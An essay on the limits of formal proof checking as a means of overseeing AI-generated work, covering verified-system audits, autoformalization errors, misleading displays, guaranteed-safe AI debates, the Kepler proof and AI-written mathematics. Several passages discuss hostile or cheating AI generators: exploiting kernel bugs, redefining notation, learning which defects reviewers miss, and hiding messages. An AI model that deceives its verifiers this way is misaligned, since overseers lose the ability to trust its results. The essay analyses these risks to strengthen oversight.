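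Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) report the most thorough audit in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, which covers three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, that each keep copies of the same data on several computers. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications, testing the systems with a fuzzer (a program that feeds in large numbers of unusual inputs) for the network and the file system, and checking whether bugs known from other systems also occurred in these.

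| Where the fault was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that a server carries out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | Two of the faults could make the tools pass incorrect programs |
| Shim layer, the code between the verified part and the operating system or network | 11 | Verdi's server crashed if a client's request arrived in pieces |

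The team spent more than eight months looking for bugs and found none in the protocols themselves, the rules by which the computers agree on the data. Such protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and when the team reviewed known bugs in unverified systems, they found many protocol errors even in mature ones. The proofs therefore seem to have prevented the kind of error they covered.

One Chapar bug shows how a valid proof can fail to protect a program's users. The verified algorithm assumed a reliable network, but Chapar's servers exchanged updates by a method that can deliver the same message twice. In the bug, a client sets a stored value to "NA" and then to "Request". A second client reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under another name. The first update then arrives again and resets the value to "NA". A third client sees the reply but not the request that caused it, which the system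 was supposed to rule out.

Although Fonseca and colleagues classify only two of the 16 faults as specification faults, the 11 shim faults also involved a wrong statement, because in each case the proof relied on a false assumption about the surrounding code. These assumptions are in a few hundred lines of code at the edges of the verified part, which is much less to search than the operating system or the verifier. The team's testing tool, aimed at those edges, could detect 13 of the 16 faults automatically.

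The IronFleet case is closer to the empty-list example. If a client asks a server to add one to a counter and the network delivers the request twice, the server can add two and still meet the specification. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT's course notes on the audit, uses this kind of guarantee to show how a specification may be too weak or too strong.

The three audited systems were all research prototypes, and the team did not look for bugs in the operating system, the core verifier or the hardware. Nobody knows how many bugs they missed.

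### A compression library written by AI agents

The generator in a more recent case was an AI system. Ten AI agents, working on their own, wrote a compression library called lean-zip in Lean and proved theorems about it. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) gives one of the main theorems. In ordinary notation it is roughly:

∀ data, level : size(data) < 2³⁰ ⇒ decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

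The theorem guarantees that if you compress any file smaller than about a gigabyte and decompress the result, you get the original back. This property is valuable, but it doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller. A "compressor" and "decompressor" that both return their input unchanged would satisfy the theorem. The lean-zip project also proved properties of the compression format, so it did not rely on this theorem alone.

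The theorem also covers only files that the library's own compressor produced, but decompression programs often open files from unknown sources, some of which are hostile.

For the audit, the blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that the auditor, a Claude agent, would not give up when it learned that the code had been verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, making 105,823,818 test runs, and wrote 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on similar software. It found no memory errors in the code that Lean generated from the library, but it found two faults elsewhere.

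The first was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. A ZIP file lists the size of its contents, and lean-zip used that number without checking it. A 156-byte file that listed its contents as several exabytes made the program request more memory than the machine had, and crash. The ordinary unzip program checks the listed size first.

The second was in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime computed an allocation size of 24 + n bytes. On a 64-bit machine, sums wrap around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 it allocated only 23 bytes. It then tried to read n bytes into that space and overwrote the memory after it. The proofs about lean-zip assumed that the runtime works.

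The blogger considers the clean result for the library's own code the most remarkable. It is good evidence about memory safety but weaker evidence about the theorems, because fuzzers of this kind mainly detect crashes and memory errors, and Lean already prevents most memory errors, even in unproved code. A library that compressed files incorrectly without crashing could have passed many of the same tests. The theorem rules out that error for the files it covers.

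All of these audits found that the proved part held up well and that faults were concentrated just outside it. This is encouraging for anyone who can choose what to prove, but less reassuring for oversight, because a generator that controls the specification also controls where the proved part ends.

### When a translation changes the claim

Most claims start out in ordinary language and have to be translated into formal statements. Language models increasingly do this translation, which researchers call autoformalization. A small error can turn a famous open problem into an easy one.

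The Collatz conjecture is about positive whole numbers. Suppose a model translates it as a claim about all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Zero is even, and half of zero is zero, so the sequence that starts at zero never reaches 1. The formal statement is therefore false, and a generator can disprove it in a few lines. The disproof would be valid, so every independent checker would accept it, and unlike Kumar's file, it would not need a bug in the kernel.

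Lean's conventions lead to similar mistakes. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and division by zero gives 0. These conventions are convenient and harmless to people who know about them, but a textbook statement copied symbol by symbol may become false, or true for a reason that has nothing to do with the textbook.

The kernel can't catch any of this. Lean rejects malformed statements, such as one that adds a number to a list, but the wrong Collatz statement is well formed. The share of a model's translations that Lean accepts is therefore only an upper limit on the share that are faithful.

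A measured rate of faithful translation depends on who judged the translations. A second language model can translate the formal statement back into English and compare the result with the original. This takes little effort, but the second model may make the same mistake as the first. It might translate the faulty Collatz statement as "every natural number eventually reaches 1", which sounds right to a reader who takes the natural numbers to start at one. A specialist in both the mathematics and Lean is a better judge, but such people are scarce and can also miss that the statement includes zero.

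The error rate among accepted proofs may also be much higher than the error rate among translations. Suppose a model translates 100 hard problems, 90 of them faithfully and ten in a way that makes them easy. If the generator can prove 20% of the faithful statements and 90% of the easy ones, the kernel accepts 18 proofs of faithful statements and nine of unfaithful ones. A third of the accepted proofs then prove the wrong statement, even though only a tenth of the translations were wrong. The same effect appears whenever translation mistakes tend to make statements easier to prove. Training that rewards accepted proofs could make the problem worse if the same model also writes the statements.

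Programs raise the same problem. Suppose a user has the faulty sorting program in Python, and an AI system rewrites it in Lean to prove it correct. The rewritten version may handle repeated numbers properly, because sorting programs usually do. The proof then covers the corrected program while the user keeps running the faulty one. Running both versions on many random lists would probably expose the difference, if some of the lists contain repeats. Writing the program in Lean from the start avoids the translation, but the user then has to trust Lean's compiler.

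### When the screen shows a different formula

Even a careful reader can approve the wrong statement if the proof assistant displays it misleadingly. The kernel works on an internal expression that contains every detail, but people read a shortened version because the full expression would be unreadable.

In Lean, for example, the fraction 1/2 means one half if the numbers are real numbers. If they are natural numbers, Lean rounds down and 1/2 is 0. The statement "1/2 ≠ 0" is therefore true for the reals and false for the naturals. Lean's usual display leaves out which kind of number is meant, so both statements look like this:

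1 / 2 ≠ 0

If someone proves the statement about real numbers, copies what the screen shows, and pastes it back into Lean without context, Lean parses it as the false statement about natural numbers.

Freek Wiedijk named this kind of failure Pollack-inconsistency, after Robert Pollack, who had written about what it takes to believe a machine-checked proof. Roughly, a proof assistant is Pollack-inconsistent if it can prove a statement whose displayed form leads to a contradiction when read back in. This can happen even when the logic and the kernel are consistent. The simplest protection is for the program to check that each formula's displayed form reads back as the same formula before showing it, and to add detail if it doesn't.

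The fraction above is at worst a nuisance if the author is honest. A hostile generator can go further and define its own notation, as in Rute's file that redefined the plus sign. A person who checks such a file on screen is trusting the display code, which is usually much larger than the kernel and wasn't built to resist attack. Comparator avoids this risk because it doesn't rely on what the screen shows.

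### Proofs about the physical world

Proving a claim about drones or viruses requires a formal description of how the world behaves as well as a specification of what is acceptable. *Automation and Validation*, a December 2025 blog post by someone who did some work for Amazon's drone programme, describes looking into collision-avoidance software that came with a formal proof. The software was guaranteed to work if two objects were flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, which real aircraft don't do.

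The post concludes that people are far more likely to prove the wrong thing than to be misled by a bug in the theorem prover. It appeared before language models found the kernel bugs of 2026, but the comparison still seems sound for authors who want their proofs to be right.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, generalized this worry into an argument against proposals for provably safe AI. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and the physical world isn't one. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to check its landing computer. The tool could guarantee that the design of the computer system was free of certain errors, but not that the rover would land safely or that the computer had no defective transistors. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and programming accounts for about a fifth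 of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

Living things are harder to model than landings. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the virus and a human body over years. In 2022, a leading research group simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a simulation would also need accurate data about the body's initial state. Dickson also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

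Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the guaranteed-safe paper, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model does not have to be exact. It can be a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows for everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If this is true, and the equipment is safe at every temperature below 50, nobody needs to know the exact temperature or the starting state of every component.

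Ammann applies this to viruses. To prove that a virus can't infect people, one would show that no pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells lets the virus in. This method errs toward rejection, so it would also exclude some useful gene therapies, which need to enter cells too. It needs far less computation than simulating a body, but it is sound only if infection always depends on a single pair of proteins, which biologists would have to establish by experiment. It also leaves out harm by other routes, such as Dickson's example of a genetic sequence that somebody inserts directly into cells.

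The dispute is partly about what the defenders promised. Dickson reads them as hoping to guarantee a failure rate of 0%. Martinez Suñe answered that the approach does not rely on this, because the specification can include a probability of harm. That fairly describes the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, which allows bounds on that probability. It fits Tegmark and Omohundro less well, since they wrote of AI systems that provably never lie or escape.

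Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used testing library for Python, raises other objections in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The first is that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far too many for formal tools to handle. Ammann largely agrees but replies that the guarantees are about the effects of the AI system's outputs, and that a separate component checks those outputs before anything acts on them. This reply seems adequate, since a kernel can check a sorting program without any information about the model that wrote it.

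The more serious objection is that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds dismisses the idea that anyone can build overapproximations that are both sound and useful, and calls the programme "vaporware" until somebody demonstrates it. Another commenter thought the label unfair, since the paper was less than a year old and several projects were under way.

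A sound model is easy to build but may be useless. A model that lets the temperature take any value is sound, but nobody can use it to prove that anything is safe. Tightening the model makes proofs possible, but it also raises the risk that the real system will behave in a way the model rules out. For a power grid, engineers have decades of measurements to help them choose the limits. They have very little evidence for a new virus, and perhaps none for a crowd's reaction to a political message.

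Ammann would add a monitor that compares the running system with the model's predictions and hands control to a simpler backup system if they disagree. This is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and the monitor tests that. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitors but goes too far in saying that one would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The monitor helps only if the mismatch shows up in something it measures, and early enough for the backup to act. It can catch a drone drifting slowly off course in time, but it can't help once a DNA synthesis machine's wrong product has shipped.

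Some versions of the backup design also need less proof. One controller does the ordinary work, and the proof shows only that, for the next couple of steps, this controller will keep the system in states from which the cautious backup can recover. The system renews the proof as it runs. The engineers still need a backup they trust and a correct description of the states from which it can recover.

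### Moving the judgment into a list

The argument over DNA synthesis shows what defenders can gain by changing the statement. Hatfield-Dodds says that asking a machine to prove its DNA safe for humans amounts to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro answers that nobody proposed this. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else. (The critics had some excuse for their reading. The original proposal also described design software that would release only designs provably safe for humans.)

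The new claim is much easier to formalise, because software can compare a requested sequence with a list letter by letter. The board, however, still has to judge the biology of each sequence, and if it approves a dangerous one, the proof remains valid and the machine makes the sequence. The arrangement also produces false rejections, because researchers who want a new sequence have to wait for the board. It still protects against an AI system that tries to order a sequence the board has not reviewed, provided that the machine matches its description.

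That condition again raises Dickson's question about the machine in front of us. Ammann suggests combining cryptographic methods, which would show that a certificate belongs to a particular system, with tamper-resistant hardware, and accepts that people must be able to trust the hardware. Inspecting that hardware is physical work that a proof checker's kernel cannot do.

Omohundro also argues that engineers cope with a complicated world by using design rules, such as those for computer chips, which give strong assurance that a product behaves as intended. One could write such rules in Lean and prove that a design follows them, which would be useful against careless designers. But people developed these rules for designers who wanted the product to work. A generator aiming to make a bridge collapse could search for a design that obeys every rule and fails in a way the rules don't cover. A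 proof of compliance would then not show that the bridge is safe, just as a proof that a program's output is ordered does not show that the program sorts its input.

### Questions that never reach the kernel

Ammann says formal models suit dangers in areas that scientists understand well and that aren't chaotic, such as electrical grids, supply chains and computer hardware, but not problems that depend on what individual people do. Ammann also doesn't consider them promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify what would be safe. A commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work this leaves, but nobody in the discussion that followed gave a figure.

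A single percentage would mean little anyway, because it depends on how one counts questions. Some examples give a better idea of where the boundary lies:

| What people want to know | A statement a kernel could receive | What remains for someone else to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Does this program sort? | The output is ordered and rearranges the input | Whether the running program matches the definition |
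| Can a hostile file corrupt the program's memory? | No input makes the program write outside its own memory | The compiler, runtime and hardware |
| Will this machine make dangerous DNA? | It makes only sequences on the list | Which sequences belong on the list |
| Will this drone hit anything? | It keeps its distance if winds and other aircraft stay within stated limits | Whether they do |
| Will this chatbot mislead people? | None that anybody knows how to write | Everything |

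The first two questions keep nearly all of their meaning when written as formal statements. By the fourth, the formal statement assumes a good part of what the original question asked. In the last row, any formal statement would replace the original question with a different one.

Ammann suggested proving that a problem has only one correct solution. The AI system could then either give that solution or decline, so its reply would carry at most one bit of information and leave no room for a hidden message. A commenter on Ammann's post extended this to manipulation, proposing to assume that people are safe from any psychological attack of fewer than N bits and let them use the system no more than N times. This rule is easy to state formally, and a kernel could check that a system obeys it. But the commenter admits that nobody knows a good value for N, and finding one is a question of psychology.

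If nobody can write the statement to be proved, the kernel has nothing to check and gives no verdict. This shouldn't count toward the kernel's error rate, because the kernel hasn't falsely accepted or rejected anything, but it does limit how much of oversight a kernel can take over. The consequences depend on the rules around the kernel. The hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro propose runs only programs with a proof, so useful systems that nobody can specify would never run. A company that proves what it can and ships the rest would release those systems without a proof.

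Developers who can't formalise the property they care about may also be tempted to substitute a statement they can prove. Nobody can formalise "never give harmful advice", so a company might instead prove that its chatbot will "never print a word from this list", which is easy to formalise. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the company would be wrong to tell its customers that the chatbot is provably safe, because it could still give terrible advice without using any of those words.

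## People and proof checkers judging the same work

Mathematicians have sometimes had both people and a proof checker examine the same result, which makes it possible to compare what each missed. The best-documented case is the Kepler conjecture, the claim that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. That pyramid fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%.

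### The referees of the Kepler proof

Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in August 1998. According to Plus Magazine, it had 250 pages of ordinary mathematical argument and over three gigabytes of computer code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, assigned twelve referees. They had reason to be careful because false proofs of the conjecture had appeared before. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) recalls publishing counterexamples to one that a Berkeley professor had claimed around 1990.

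The referees gave up after four years, unable to certify the whole proof. They had checked many individual assertions and found each one essentially correct, and the chief referee, Gábor Fejes Tóth, said he was 99% certain of the proof. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, had hoped for a complete verification and said afterwards that they had failed.

*A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) quotes an editors' foreword that explains why the proof was hard to referee. Much of the proof was a long list of inequalities with little internal structure, so confirming one inequality told a referee little about the next. If a proof rests on 1,000 such inequalities and one is false, a referee who tests 300 at random has a 70% chance of missing it.

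The full proof appeared in 2006 without complete certification. While preparing a more detailed version, Hales and others found that one argument assumed, without enough justification, that certain regions could be treated as simple polygons. The repair needed a new section of more than ten pages. The referees were right about the theorem and the general approach, but they missed this gap. A kernel would have rejected a formal version with the same gap.

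### What the formal proof covered

Hales had announced the Flyspeck project in 2003, partly out of frustration with the refereeing. Its aim was a formal proof of the conjecture. The proof took an international team about 20 years of combined work and ran to roughly half a million lines of code, mostly in the proof assistant HOL Light, whose kernel is a few hundred lines long.

The argument supposes that a denser packing exists and looks at a small cluster of balls around one central ball. The connections between neighbouring balls form a network, and a computer lists every network that a counterexample could have. Further calculations then show that no real balls can be arranged in any of these ways. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, give the size of each part and how long a computer takes to check it:

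| Part of the proof | Size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Main argument, which assumes some of the calculations below | about 300 pages of text | about 5 hours |
| List of possible networks | 18,762 networks | a few hours |
| Linear programs that rule the networks out | 43,078 programs | about 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | nearly 1,000, split into more than 23,000 | about 5,000 processor-hours |

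The team finished in 2014, having corrected hundreds of small errors. They also found a bug in the original program that listed the networks. The bug had done no harm in the original proof, but it had caused an early draft of the new proof to omit two networks, each of which was a possible counterexample.

However, the referees and the kernel checked different proofs of the same theorem. In 2007 Christian Marchal published a better way of dividing up space, and Hales rewrote the whole argument around it. Hales and colleagues therefore say they can't vouch for the original proof or its code.

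### What people still had to read

The blog post *Is the human referee becoming expendable in mathematics?* (2014) quotes what Hales told *New Scientist* about referees when the project ended: "Their opinion about the correctness of the proof no longer matters." The official account is more careful. Somebody still has to run the proof, look for unapproved axioms, and confirm that the formal statement is the Kepler conjecture. In ordinary notation, the statement is:

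∀V : Packing(V) ⇒ ∃c ∀r ≥ 1 : |V ∩ B(0, r)| ≤ πr³/√18 + c·r²

Here V is the set of centres of balls with radius 1, and B(0, r) is a large spherical container of radius r. The left side of the inequality is the number of centres inside the container. Each ball has 1/r³ of the container's volume, so dividing both sides by r³ gives a density of at most π/√18 + c/r. The c/r term allows for edge effects and approaches zero as r grows.

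"There is a c" must come before "for every r" because the statement requires one value of c that works for containers of every size. If somebody had written ∀r ≥ 1 ∃c instead, the theorem would hold even if the Kepler conjecture were false, since any container holds only finitely many balls and one could choose a large enough c for each container separately. The kernel would accept a short proof of that version, which contains exactly the same symbols as the correct one.

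To help readers understand the symbols, Hales and colleagues proved a list of simple facts about them. One is that squaring the square root of x gives x. Another is that the formal π is close to the sums of a well-known series for π.

The list of networks had been checked in another proof assistant, Isabelle, and no tool could transfer that proof to HOL Light. So people translated the statement of the result and its definitions by hand, and the HOL Light proof takes the translated statement as an assumption. Half a million lines of checked code depend on that translation being correct, and both the official account and Hales's later one identify it as the weakest point of the project.

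### Trust that comes from reading and reuse

Long before Flyspeck, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that formal proofs could not replace this kind of human attention. They observed that mathematicians come to believe a theorem as colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use it in their own work, which tends to expose mistakes. A derivation from axioms rarely convinces them by itself. Formal proofs that programs are correct are long and tedious, so De Millo and colleagues expected that nobody would read them or build on them, and that they would therefore never earn the same trust.

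The Kepler conjecture gives this argument some support. Marchal found his improvement by thinking about how the proof worked, and checking the old proof would not have produced it. Mathematicians have also used one of the proof's main inequalities to settle two other open problems.

But the refereeing also shows where the argument fails. A Cambridge University Press blog post describes Hales's proof as too much for the ordinary social processes of mathematics, even though it concerned a famous problem and twelve experts had agreed to read it. Most proofs get far less attention. Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky warned that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct.

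The best reply to De Millo and colleagues is that a kernel can establish that the conclusion follows without anyone reading the proof. People may still want to read the proof to understand it. Somebody also has to read the statement, because a kernel doesn't check whether it is the real Kepler conjecture or a version with the quantifiers swapped.

The main reason to trust the kernel and the library of definitions is still that people have read and reused them. If a widely used library defined a group wrongly, theorems about groups would soon fail or look absurd, and somebody would notice. A definition that appears in only one AI-written file has not been tested in this way.

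### A million lines, and a check that took five minutes

In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who helps maintain Lean's main library, mathlib, describes several AI-written proofs he had to examine that summer. The largest concerned a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model had found arrangements with more such pairs than Erdős expected.

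People checked this result first. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that OpenAI sent the proof privately to mathematicians, nine of whom signed a 19-page companion paper. Within a week of the announcement, the company Logical Intelligence had put the model's paper into Lean. Buzzard and a colleague saw that the company had proved a conditional statement, that the new result holds if a certain deep theorem of number theory does. This fairly represented the model's paper, but the theorem takes more than 100 pages to prove and nobody had formalised it.

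A month later Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete formal proof, which GPT-5.6 Sol had written in three weeks. The proof had 1.2 million lines, about half as many as mathlib had accumulated in nine years. A group of experts and a kernel both examined the result and accepted it.

In July a colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page AI-written paper that claimed to answer a 60-year-old question from Alexander Grothendieck. In an ordinary finite group with n elements, combining any element with itself n times gives the identity. Grothendieck asked whether the same holds for group schemes, a more general kind of object from algebraic geometry. The paper gave a counterexample of order 4.

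Buzzard refused to read it and asked for a Lean version, which another AI model produced within four hours. He scanned the 1,076 lines to make sure they contained only theorems and no harmful code. Then he checked that the statement used only concepts from mathlib, that it really was a claim that a counterexample existed, and that the proof compiled. This took less than five minutes.

The check took so little time because other people had already done most of the work. Buzzard could trust that "Hopf algebra" in the file meant what mathematicians mean by it, since the definition came from a library that many of them use. He also knew the subject well enough to recognise the right statement. The check relied on Lean's kernel, which almost certainly still had the flaw behind the false Collatz disproof, because its developers didn't fix it until later that month. Nothing suggests that this file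 exploited the flaw, and running the file through a repaired kernel would show whether it did.

Buzzard also reports missing an error himself. He had two language models write an exposition of some classic papers. After reading it through, he passed it to a company that was to formalise it with its AI tool. The company replied that one claim was false and supplied an explicit counterexample. He found this much more useful than being told that an argument was hard to follow.

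### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and come from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave the model.

If two referees each spent a week on every manuscript, the reviews would take 1,444 weeks, or about 28 years of one person's time. A week would also be very little time to check a claim about one of the famous problems in the collection.

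OpenAI didn't present the manuscripts as refereed work. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the company calls them raw research data, not polished papers, and that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, around 216 results have no Lean proof. According to the catalogue, some of these may contain errors, and corrections will be logged as new versions. It also says people edited the manuscript about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, but only to make it more readable.

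OpenAI had taken more responsibility for a smaller release in August. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company said that its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. But according to noze, the accompanying file gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI systems had done the reviewing.

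Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the October manuscripts and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more. Some of the revisions repaired proofs, but others corrected the statements or clarified their assumptions, which no kernel can assess.

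The 17 affected manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. This isn't an estimate of the error rate, because people could have read only a small part of the collection in one day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but expects some proofs to have errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof.

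Independent confirmation has been slower. When the manuscripts came out, IBTimes Australia reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* that mathematicians had not confirmed the claims about the best-known problems. The group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release had not endorsed those claims either.

Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician found one of his favourite problems in the collection, tried to read the solution, and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University had a similar reaction to some of the texts, though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better.

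A referee who can't follow a correct proof will reject it or give up, whereas a kernel will accept the formal version however unreadable it is. But the manuscript may still misstate the result or give a faulty argument for it, and a reader who relies on the prose may then build on a mistake that was outside what Lean checked.

### A bet on the next false proof

In September 2026 two people who work with formal methods, Max and Thomas, made a $256 bet about how well Lean experts would cope with a deceptive proof. Max wins if, within a year, somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that meets these conditions:

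- it claims a significant result and passes comparator, the tool that compares a submission with the user's own statement;
- at least two experienced Lean programmers spend time on it and discuss it in Lean's online forum;
- they or others need at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed, either because it exploits a bug or because its statement is subtly wrong.

Both expect AI systems to find and use more bugs in Lean. Max expects the experts to be fooled mainly because companies want to train their models on tasks that can be marked automatically, formal proof is the best such task available, and this kind of training keeps producing models that cheat. He has also worked in computer security, where attacks have often exploited things nobody thought to defend, such as the physics of memory chips.

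Thomas, who writes and reviews programs that extend Lean, thinks a deceptive proof would be hard to hide once people were suspicious. Experts can safely examine the plain file that comparator exports in many different ways, and an exploit usually survives only some of them. For example, the bad definition in the Collatz file fails when someone writes it out as ordinary Lean code. The commands an attacker needs also tend to stand out. He worries most that a small trick could be hidden among millions of lines of generated code.

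The false Collatz disproof shows that 48 hours is a realistic threshold, because nobody isolated the bug for three days. But Max doesn't treat the disproof as a precedent, because people who looked at the file could tell that it was a cheat.

A subtly wrong statement seems the more likely way for Max to win. Comparator can't help if the user's statement is mistaken, and Thomas admits that his analysis barely covers this case. OpenAI's October release also added many AI-written Lean proofs for people to argue about.

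The bet runs until September 2027, and nobody appears to have produced a winning proof so far. The result will need careful interpretation, because a false proof that nobody exposes would count as a win for Thomas even though it would be the worst outcome for anyone relying on Lean.

### People check the question, the machine checks the answer

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, uses this experience to propose a way of overseeing AI systems. People are bound to fail if they try to read everything a model writes, but a long proof often has a short statement, as with Fermat's Last Theorem. So the kernel should check the proof, and people should check whether the formal statement matches what they meant. Miranda thinks checking the statement is far less work than checking the proof, though still not trivial, and warns that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

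How well this works depends on the reviewers. Suppose an AI system translates 1,000 questions into formal statements and 200 of the translations are defective. If reviewers miss 5% of the defective translations, 10 get through. If the reviewers repair every defect they catch and the generator proves every statement that passes review, the kernel correctly accepts 1,000 proofs, but 10 of them (1%) prove statements that don't match the original questions.

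These rates are invented, and changing the assumptions makes a good deal of difference:

| Assumption that changes | Proofs accepted | Wrong in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10 (1.0%) |
| Reviewers discard the defects they catch instead of repairing them | 810 | 10 (1.2%) |
| The generator proves only 20% of sound statements but 90% of defective ones | 207 | 9 (4.3%) |
| Reviewers miss half of the defective statements | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |

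The case in the last row is plausible. The students in Wen's experiment accepted 48% of the wrong programs that a trained model wrote. Checking a program is a different task from reviewing a statement, but a generator that writes both the statements and the proofs could learn in the same way which defects reviewers overlook.

In the first row, kernel errors would have to cause about one false acceptance per hundred results to do as much damage as the missed defects. Proof checkers have no record of errors at close to that rate when authors are honest, so honest authors would gain more from a second reviewer of the statement than from a second kernel. A hostile generator can reuse any bug it finds, so in that case both the second reviewer and the second kernel matter.

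Nobody can yet write down what it would mean for a chatbot not to mislead people, so Miranda's belief that most of what people care about can be formalised, including love, is much too optimistic as a guide to oversight today. The proposal also depends on a person having had a question to begin with. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model generated some of the problems itself, because they were so specialised. If so, a reviewer can compare the formal statement of such a problem with the manuscript's description of it, but not with a person's original question.

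Some statements are longer than they look because they depend on new definitions. Fermat's Last Theorem needs only whole numbers, addition and powers, but a claim about a large piece of software might depend on 30 new definitions. If each has an independent 1% chance of containing a defect that reviewers miss, there is a 26% chance that at least one has such a defect. The file on Grothendieck's question took Buzzard five minutes because its statement needed no new definitions.
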